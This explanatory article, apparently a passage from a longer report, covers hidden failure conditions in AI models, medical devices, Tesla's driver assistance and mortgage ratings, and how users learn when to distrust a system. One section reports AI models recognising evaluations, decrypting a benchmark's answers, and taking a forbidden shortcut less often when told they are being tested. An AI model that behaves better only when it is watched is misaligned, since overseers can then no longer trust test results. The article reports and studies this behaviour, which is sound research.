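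They also built 1,000 formulas that predict eye pressure from people's genes, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The formulas were about equally accurate for British people, but a formula's accuracy for them barely predicted its accuracy for people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two was 0.135, where 1 would mean an identical order.

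A random seed can therefore act as a hidden condition. A hospital that tests one version of a program thoroughly can't assume that a retrained version with the same average accuracy will fail in the same places. But some of the equally accurate models may do well in the new setting too, and developers could look for them with extra tests.

The extra tests depend on good information about the condition. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an attempt to choose among models that had similar scores but different accuracy on later test data. When the researchers knew which images contained the misleading cue, the top-scoring model was also the best on the later data. When they used an automatic method to identify the cue, their choice was little better than random.

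Larger language models may be less sensitive to the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how models trained with different seeds predict the next piece of a text. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, while the smallest never did. But predictions of rare words converged more slowly and less reliably than predictions of common ones. The study measured predictions rather than errors, so it is only weak evidence that size helps least in rare conditions.

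### When better test scores do carry over

However, researchers have often plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data, and the points tend to lie close to a rising line. John Miller and colleagues documented this pattern, "accuracy on the line", in 2021. If it holds, a buyer who picks the model with the best test score will usually also get the best model for the new setting.

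Test scores can rank models correctly and still overstate how accurate they will be in use. D'Amour and colleagues tested a large network that scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs, about 10 points more than 50 smaller ones. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the large network scored 52.0% and the smaller ones 25.9%. Someone choosing by the ordinary scores would have picked the better network but badly underestimated its errors on ObjectNet.

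Even the ranking of models by their accuracy on familiar data can be wrong for most of the new cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several tasks. They then used a program to search the data from the new setting for a subset on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse. They used some of the models to find the subset and different ones to check it.

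For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, it was −0.60. They found large subsets for most other tasks too, taking a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal:

| Task | Examples from the new setting | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
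|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

One model can be more accurate than another on the whole set of images but less accurate on a subset that makes up 77% of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the better model at the old hospital is right on 80% of the subset and 95% of the remaining images, while the other model is right on 82% and 70%. The first model is more accurate overall, by 83% to 79%, because it is so far ahead on the remaining images, but it is the worse choice for 77% of patients.

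In that example, using the best overall model lowers accuracy for the 77% by only 2 points. A correlation measures how consistently the models' order reverses, not how much accuracy is lost. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT EECS that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The "could be" matters because a correlation of −0.60 allows many exceptions.

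Salaudeen and colleagues offer some evidence that the reversal did not appear merely because a program searched tens of thousands of images for one. The reversal persisted in models that the search had not used, though it was weaker when those models had a different type of design. The program had not simply collected the hardest images either, because the correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong. On random subsets, the correlation stayed strongly positive.

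But the team checked the subsets on new models, not on new patients, so a hospital can't be sure of recognising the affected patients in advance. The chest X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. Models that were better overall also did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. The team had too little information about the tissue slides to say what those in the subset had in common.

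The reversal did not appear in models trained on pictures and text together, which did the tasks without special training. Their correlations on the same subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues advise against taking this as a sign of robustness, because both settings may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes how the ranking of models can reverse even across a whole new data set. This can happen when the training data contain a misleading cue and many wrong labels, and training continues until the model reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. In an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. With many wrong labels, stopping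 training early was enough to make the two rise together again. A buyer who knows how a model was trained therefore has some basis for judging whether its ranking will carry over.

### Being tested as a condition

A system may behave differently when something reveals that people are testing it. Every test case then contains a condition that may never occur in ordinary use, so no choice of k connects the error rate in the test to the error rate in use.

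Some AI models now recognise tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. According to Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from behaviour audits, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it would in use.

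*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that gives a sense of how large the effect could be. Two Anthropic models did an artificial task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and these figures come from a single task, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

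A test can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model about the test without giving its purpose made no significant difference, but stating the correct purpose raised its success rate and stating a false one lowered it. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour.

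OpenAI has tried to make tests harder to distinguish from use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a test in which a new model continues recent real conversations, with identifying details removed. Because the conversations are recent, their mix is also close to that of current use. OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures or failure rates, because people now use AI differently.

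## What have such errors done in practice?

Blood-oxygen monitors, a driver-assistance system and mortgage securities had reassuring overall records, but each failed badly in a condition that most of its users overlooked, though no real product has error rates as tidy as System B's.

### Pulse oximeters and dark skin

A pulse oximeter clips to a fingertip and shines light through it to estimate oxygen saturation, roughly the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. A hospital can check the estimate by analysing blood from an artery, but that is slower and requires a needle.

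The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges an oximeter's accuracy by an average. According to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), testers square the difference between the two methods for every pair of measurements, average the squares across all participants and take the square root. Suppose that in a hypothetical test this typical error is 2 percentage points for 85% of the measurements and 6 points for the other 15%, which come from people with dark skin. The overall figure is just under 3 points, about half the typical error for people with dark skin.

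In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared how often pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen in black and white hospital patients receiving extra oxygen. For their letter *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, they took cases in which the oximeter showed 92–96% and counted how often the arterial blood had a saturation below 88%, which doctors call occult hypoxaemia. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), this occurred in 12% of measurements from black patients and 4% from white patients at the University of Michigan, and in 17% and 6% in a second group from several hospitals.

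The Michigan group had 1,333 white patients and 276 black patients, according to HealthDay (2021). If each patient had contributed equally to the count, the combined rate would have been about 5%. A doctor who knew only that figure would have had a fair idea of the risk for white patients but would have underestimated the risk for black patients by more than half.

Specialists already had reasons to look for this error. In a commentary summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and colleagues note that the first reports of problems in people with darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago. In 2005, Bickler and colleagues found that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. They later found that the overestimate was largest below 80% saturation, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*. In 2013 the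 FDA tried to make manufacturers' laboratory tests cover all skin colours, but it did not warn doctors and patients until February 2021, two months after Sjoding's letter.

*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, helps to explain the error. Pigment made red-light absorption less sensitive to changes in oxygen, so the oximeter's output also changed less. A patient's oxygen can therefore fall a long way while the reading falls only a little. The error is largest when the patient is in most danger, the same covariance of error and stakes that made System B so harmful.

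A fixed correction for darker skin would not fix pulse oximeters' errors. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study by Burnett and colleagues with 151,070 pairs of measurements. On average, oximeters read 0.2 points too low for white patients and 0.6 points too high for black patients. That 0.8-point gap is small, but the errors also varied more for black patients, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points against 6.3. If the errors followed a normal curve, about 15% of black patients' readings would be more than 10 points too high, compared with 5% of white patients'. Subtracting 0.8 points from black patients' readings would lower the 15% only to about 13%.

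Checking a pulse oximeter once against an arterial blood sample doesn't ensure that its later readings will be right. In US veterans' hospitals, a recent close match was some evidence that a later normal reading was right for white patients, but weaker evidence for black patients, according to *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*.

Some of the figures are disputed. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that Sjoding and most later researchers pooled oximeters from several manufacturers, so their results may not describe any particular model. Race is also a crude substitute for skin colour. An English study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, avoided both problems by testing five specific models on 903 intensive-care patients and measuring their skin tone with an instrument. All five models overestimated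 low oxygen levels, so the error does not depend only on dark skin. Advisers to the FDA concluded in 2022 that other factors, such as poor blood flow, explained part of the difference between groups.

Researchers also don't know how much harm the errors have done. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of many studies, found that occult hypoxaemia is probably more common among black patients but that the evidence on its consequences is too limited for firm conclusions. Patients with occult hypoxaemia do worse, but they may have been sicker to begin with.

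Oximeter errors that depend on the patient are worse than uniform ones for several reasons. A patient's skin colour is the same at every reading, so repeating the measurement may repeat the error, and a second oximeter may share it. Oximeters are also tested in laboratories on healthy volunteers, who rarely have the poor circulation of critically ill patients. During the Covid-19 pandemic, patients in England used oximeters at home, where nobody was taking the arterial blood samples that could have exposed a false reading.

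The case differs from System B in two ways. Anyone could see the patient's skin, so the condition was hidden only from people who didn't know it mattered. Oximeters also made errors in the usual condition, missing 4–6% of the white patients in Sjoding's comparison. The error rate roughly tripled for black patients, rather than jumping from zero to one half as in System B.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to test oximeters across the range of skin colours. It also proposes a prominent label statement for devices that perform comparably across them, according to Healthcare Dive. The 2022 advisers had also proposed a stricter limit on the average error. That would help, but a device could meet a limit of 2 points and still typically be wrong by 1 point for 85% of measurements and by 4.5 points for the rest.

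The guidance was still not final in late 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed it on an "under construction" list, below two lists of priorities. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. Manufacturers have begun to respond, and Medtronic has obtained FDA clearance for a processor that it says is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

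Researchers are still finding medical uses where the error matters. Sleep clinics often count an interruption in breathing only if the oximeter shows a large enough fall in oxygen. A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that this method picked up about 20% fewer of the interruptions visible in airflow records for black participants than for white ones, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). Clinics may therefore be underestimating how severe sleep apnea is in black patients.

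### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives a car along its route while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla has used very large numbers to encourage trust in it. In one post on X, the company wrote that its cars together cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, quotes this post among others.

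Half a million miles every 3.5 minutes is about 200 million miles a day. But the total appears to include miles that people drove themselves, and it does not show how many were in fog. Even a crash rate for FSD alone could hide a dangerous condition. Suppose, as an invented example, that poor visibility made up 1% of its miles and made crashes 20 times as likely. The overall crash rate would be only 19% higher than the rate in clear weather.

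In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Sun glare, fog and airborne dust can stop a camera from seeing the road, so Tesla added software to detect when this happens and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the software either failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. In several, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

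FSD's error rate in poor visibility is unknown. NHTSA has counted nine crashes, one fatal and two others with injuries, and was looking into six more, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. The count may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking for the number of miles driven with FSD each month and how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. To calculate a crash rate for fog, it would also need the number of miles driven in fog. People crash in fog too, so the nine crashes alone are not enough to tell whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver.

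NHTSA learned of the problem through a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work the next day on an update to the software that detects poor visibility. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after four such reports. In March 2026 it moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

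Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 the company announced a new way of processing camera data, which it said eliminated the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars were using it. Tesla may have made matters worse in 2024, when it turned the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it changed the alert, and for any evidence that changes meant to reduce needless braking made the system miss more real hazards. Such a tradeoff could improve average performance and still make driving in fog more dangerous.

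NHTSA asked Tesla to answer by 12 August 2026 and to state whether it planned a recall for each relevant change.

Poor visibility is especially dangerous here because it can defeat several protections at once. It can obscure the cameras' view, prevent the software from detecting the problem, and make it harder for the driver who is supposed to take over to see. A fog bank also affects hundreds of camera images in a row, whereas an isolated error might disappear with the next image.

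Misplaced trust adds to the danger, because a driver who has had months of uneventful trips has less reason to keep watching closely. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Drivers who believe this may do more of their FSD driving in bad weather, where the system performs worst.

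A driver can see fog, unlike bilirubin in a blood sample, but can't see whether FSD is working properly in it. Tesla knew in 2021 that visibility mattered, since it wrote software to detect the problem. NHTSA has obtained a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. The agency does not describe the document's contents in its letter.

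### Mortgage securities before 2008

A mortgage security gives investors a share of the repayments on a pool of home loans. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how banks made apparently safe investments from risky loans by dividing the claims on each pool into layers called tranches. The senior tranche loses nothing until the junior tranche has lost everything.

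Investors relied on credit ratings, which summarise how likely a security is to pay what it promises. According to the rating agency Fitch, only 0.19% of company bonds with the top rating, AAA, defaulted within ten years. By mid-2007, about 37,000 issues of mortgage and similar securities in the US also had that rating. Fitch based some of these ratings on a model in which house prices kept rising by a few per cent a year, as they had on average over the previous 50 years.

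This left out one condition, a fall in house prices. Coval and colleagues begin with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default and otherwise pay $1. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing. If the bonds always default together, it has a 10% chance, so dividing the pool makes neither tranche safer than the original bonds.

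Banks also repackaged tranches from different pools and divided them again. In the example, a junior tranche has a 19% chance of failing. If a bank pools it with the junior tranche from another pair of bonds, the new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail, which has a 3.6% chance of happening if all the defaults are independent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that house prices rise nine times in ten, when each bond has a 5% chance of default, and fall one time in ten, when each has a 55% chance. The average chance of default is still 10%.

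| Chance of failure | If defaults are independent | With house prices, on average | When house prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| Senior tranche | 1% | 3.3% | 30% |
| Senior tranche of repackaged junior tranches | 3.6% | 7.2% | 64% |

An analyst who checked only how often single bonds default would see no difference between the first two columns. But the repackaged tranche, which looked much safer than a single bond, is more likely than the bond to fail when house prices fall. The same variance between conditions made the backup computer programs fail together.

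Coval and colleagues also simulated a more realistic case, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of the pool, and the senior tranche absorbed anything above that. They then repackaged the 40 middle tranches and divided them in the same way. They rated the results under different assumptions about the bonds (the table leaves out pluses and minuses):

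| Assumption about the bonds | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche after repackaging |
|---|---|---|
| 5% default, correlation 20% | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% default | AAA | BBB |
| 10% default | A | Below the scale |
| Correlation 40% | A | B |
| Correlation 60% | BBB | C |

BBB is the lowest grade that counts as a relatively safe investment, and in Fitch's records 95% of bonds rated C defaulted within ten years. An error of 2.5 percentage points in the default rate would have lowered the individual bonds' rating only slightly, but it was enough to remove the repackaged tranche's AAA rating. With a 10% default rate, that tranche lost half of its expected payment. Changing the correlation does not affect the average loss on the bonds, so no amount of data on that average could have revealed the mistake.

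The simulation also understated the risk by treating defaults in different pools as independent. A national fall in house prices would affect many pools together, which would do the most harm to the tranches that looked safest.

On a conference call in March 2007, an employee of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what would happen if house prices stopped rising. Fitch answered that its model would begin to break down, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. A 2% fall might damage even securities rated AA or AAA.

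Most investors found out that the ratings were wrong when borrowers began to default. In 2007 the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in repackaged pools of mortgages and other consumer loans, including 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Twenty-seven of 30 such tranches that the bank Merrill Lynch sold that year with AAA ratings fell to "junk", a grade for risky debt. An index of mortgage securities rated BBB, which had traded as high as 98, had fallen to about 5 by August 2008.

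Sales of new securities of this kind fell from about $100 billion a quarter at their peak to less than $5 billion in early 2008. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required US regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, and it required many of the firms that package loans to keep part of the risk. Later rules also require rating agencies to publish the assumptions that most affect a rating and show how the rating would change if those assumptions were wrong. An investor in 2026 can therefore look up the kind of information that First Pacific Advisors had to ask for.

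By 2006, mortgage lending had all the features that make condition-dependent error dangerous. The mix of loans had changed, with lending to borrowers with weak credit growing from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Over the same period, those borrowers took larger loans relative to the value of their homes and gave less proof of income. There was little data on how such loans would perform in a downturn.

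The losses also came when investors could least afford them. Coval and colleagues compare two securities with the same chance of default. One defaults if there is a hurricane, whatever the state of the economy, and the other defaults only if the stock market falls below a certain level. A rating based on the chance of default would be the same for both, but senior tranches resembled the second, which loses money when its owner's other investments are also doing badly.

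Unlike an ordinary hidden condition, such as high bilirubin in a patient's blood, this one arose partly because people trusted the ratings. Regulators let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other relatively safe securities, which increased demand for the AAA ones. That demand made borrowing cheaper for home buyers and helped to push up house prices, which could then fall further.

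The hidden condition was not the only reason the ratings failed. The agencies underestimated average default rates, and an error in one of Moody's models had wrongly given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities. Some people in the industry knew the ratings were poor. One analyst wrote in an email that her agency's model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk. Issuers paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a financial reason not to examine the deals too closely. However, the Bank for International Settlements had concluded in 2005 that this conflict of interest was no worse than for ordinary bonds.

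Downgrades and market prices are also imperfect measures of how wrong the ratings were. A downgraded security may still pay in full, and forced sales pushed prices down during the crisis. In the simulation, doubling the default rate to 10% reduced the expected payment on an original senior tranche by only 0.01%. The AAA rating was much more accurate for those tranches than for the ones that banks had repackaged.

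## Can users learn when to distrust a system?

The investment firm that questioned Fitch in 2007 learned from Fitch's answers when the ratings would fail. Most users of a system have nobody to ask, so they have to work out its weaknesses from the mistakes they see. How well they can do this depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their number.

### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied people who get advice from a program and then make the final decision, such as a doctor who uses predictions of which patients will soon return to hospital. The error boundary separates the inputs on which the program is right from those on which it is wrong. The doctor has a rough idea of this boundary and uses it to decide when to override the program. If that idea is mistaken, the doctor will accept some bad advice and reject some good.

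An error boundary is simple if a short description covers the errors. A program that is wrong only for young patients with low blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that is also wrong for old patients with high blood pressure. A boundary is random to the extent that the best description fails to separate errors from correct answers. If the first program is right for one in ten of those young patients, its boundary is slightly random.

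To test how these properties affect learning, Bansal and colleagues hired people online to play a game set on an assembly line. Players had to decide whether each object was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. If they accepted Marvin's advice, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead press a button that computed the right answer but earned them nothing. A random rule determined which objects were defective, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin erred. They saw the result after every round.

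With these payoffs, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right, because at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 4 cents) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16 cents). A player who can't tell when Marvin errs should therefore accept everything if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, and nothing if it is right less often. A player who knows when Marvin errs can accept only the right answers, earning 4 cents for each and avoiding the losses.

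One player's Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on those, but then lost money on small blue ones. The player learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally realised that colour didn't matter. Most of the player's mistakes came before round 45.

Each setting had 25 players, and on average their scores got closer to the best possible score as they played. They earned more when a single description such as "small circles" covered the errors than when describing them took two. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which meant more possible explanations for each mistake.

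The team also varied how random the boundary was. If small circles are the problem, the settings and the average pay for accepting Marvin's advice were as follows:

| Error rate, small circles | Error rate, other objects | Pay for accepting, small circles | Pay for accepting, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents |
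| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent |

The share of players who chose the better action rose towards 100% when Marvin never erred on other objects, although more randomness made learning harder. It stayed close to 50% when Marvin erred on both sides of the boundary. Low pay may be part of the reason, because players in that setting gained an average of only 1 cent from accepting advice they should have trusted.

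The results may overstate how well the players performed, since the team dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. A user of System B would also have far fewer errors to learn from. System B makes one error in 100 uses on average, so even someone who heard about every error immediately would need about 500 uses to see five.

### Strict rules that look random

Marvin's players could see every feature that mattered, but in practice a person and a program often have different information. A doctor may know that a patient isn't taking their medicine, while the program may have more recent laboratory results. Bansal and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason why a boundary can be random, because cases that are different for the program look the same to the person.

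Suppose a blood test is wrong for every patient with high bilirubin and right for everyone else. A laboratory that measures bilirubin can use that one value to predict exactly when the test will be wrong. Now suppose a doctor can see only the patient's age, and that 10% of older patients and 1% of younger ones have high bilirubin. The test will seem to the doctor to err at random, more often for older patients but sometimes for younger ones too, which is the two-sided pattern that Marvin's players could hardly learn.

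Even after 10,000 patients, the doctor would know the 10% and 1% rates very precisely but still couldn't tell which older patients had wrong results. With the payoffs from the game, the doctor would be right to accept every result, including the wrong ones, because both rates are below 20%.

Updates can also make users' knowledge of a system's errors outdated. In a companion study, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that updating a program to a more accurate version can make the person and program perform worse together. This happens when the new version makes errors in cases where the user has learned to trust the program.

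For example, suppose a laboratory that measures bilirubin sends the 2% of patients in System B's bad condition to another test that is always right, so it reports no wrong results. An update then moves the errors to a different 1% of patients, for whom the new version is wrong half the time. This halves System B's average error rate to 0.5%. But if nobody tells the laboratory about the change, it will keep sending only the original 2% to the other test, and 0.5% of the results it reports will be wrong.

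Such changes are hard to avoid because models trained in the same way can fail in different places, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers train new versions with an added penalty for errors on cases the previous version got right. They also think a slightly less accurate model can be the better choice if its errors are easier for users to learn.

### Guessing from one answer to another

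Nobody can try a general-purpose chatbot on every question, so people guess what it can do from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 kinds of task in areas such as law, mathematics and logic.

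For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. A small language model trained on the responses could predict fairly well which pairs would prompt a change, and it predicted more changes after wrong answers than after right ones.

Expectations that make sense for a human expert can be wrong for a language model. Llama-2 70B, an openly available model from 2023, worked out a quantity in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions in one puzzle, but not in a nearly identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

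A better model can have a higher error rate in use if its successes lead people to ask it questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who finds that the first model can only do arithmetic will ask it nothing else and see no errors, while a user who watches the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

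The second model also gives that user correct answers to calculus questions that the first model couldn't answer, so it is worse only if mistakes do enough harm. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well each model's performance matched people's expectations, for users with different tolerance for mistakes. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest for a user who would rely on any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, but lowest for a user who required 99%.

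However, the gap at 99% was small. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest score at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues also estimated people's expectations with the model trained on the survey, using 500 pairs of questions, so this is weak evidence that people are worse at judging stronger models. More worryingly, the scores imply that whichever of the eight models people were using, they would have been a little over 60% confident, on average, that it would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. This is because a score at the 99% setting is close to one minus people's average confidence on those questions.

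Other experiments suggest that people often respond to errors by trusting AI less in general. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that researchers had set to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on either easier or harder tasks. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which an error by one AI system made people doubt other systems too, and this doubt spread more broadly than it did after a comparable human error.

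Someone who loses trust in System B after a bad result and stops using it avoids the 2% of uses in which it is unreliable, but also gives up the 98% in which it is never wrong.

### More accurate models, similar surprises

In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger language models with more training in following instructions gave plausible wrong answers more often than earlier models, which often avoided questions they couldn't answer. People who checked the answers frequently missed the mistakes. Those models are now several generations old.

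Rabanser and colleagues provide more recent evidence from 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They built an AI agent from each model and tested it on 165 questions from GAIA, which require steps such as searching the web and reading files, and 26 airline requests from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They had the agents attempt each task five times, and also tested them with reworded instructions, broken tools and data in unfamiliar formats.

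The team scored the agents on twelve measures of reliability, covering how consistent, robust, predictable and safe they were. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The measure of consistency is closely related to whether users can learn an error boundary. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, it scores (2p − 1)² for that task. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but experience would not reveal when the second will fail. Consistency remained low even for recent models, although the team chose settings that reduce randomness where it could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger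 ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning also made many models less accurate, particularly on GAIA, though the newest models generally did somewhat better. Most models handled broken tools and unfamiliar formats well. Sensitivity to wording is hard for users to detect, because someone who has phrased a request one way has no reason to suspect that another phrasing would have worked.

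Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention because models are still far from always being right on realistic tasks. They agree that a model that was always right would also be perfectly reliable. Their evidence comes from only two sets of tasks, one of them small, and more accurate models have appeared since May 2026. Those models may be more predictable, but results from the previous two years give little reason to assume that greater accuracy made them so.

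### Mistakes that users don't report

Marvin's players learned from immediate feedback, which chatbot users rarely get. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model flagged some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Sometimes ChatGPT confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it. In other cases it answered a different question from the one the user meant, and neither side mentioned it.

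Some of these users may have noticed the failure and left. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures with no sign from the user fell to 50%. A developer relying on complaints would still miss half of the failures in those conversations.

When Potts and Sudhof had four more recent models answer 2,000 of the single messages, the failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to less than 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still "invisible", but that was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers. The more informative result is that confident wrong answers were still among the three most common types of failure.

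The labels are also uncertain. Two AI models agreed on 94% of judgements about whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

Visible failures were most over-represented in conversations about software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because programmers can check the answers and have the expertise to spot mistakes. Users are less likely to discover a pattern of errors in subjects where checking is slow or requires knowledge they don't have.

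Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting mistakes. In an experiment described in *Bias in the Loop*, people accepted more of an AI's wrong suggestions when they had to type in a correct value to flag an error. Their existing attitudes to AI apparently mattered more than what they saw during the experiment. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while the accuracy of the AI's early suggestions made no meaningful difference.

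Users learn proportionally more slowly when they miss errors. A user who notices only one in five of System B's errors will need about 2,500 uses to notice five of them, instead of 500.

### Attention and steady reliability

Knowing that a system can fail doesn't help a user who has stopped watching it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant at a high or low level or switched between the two every ten minutes.

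After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. When people had no other tasks, this difference disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently.

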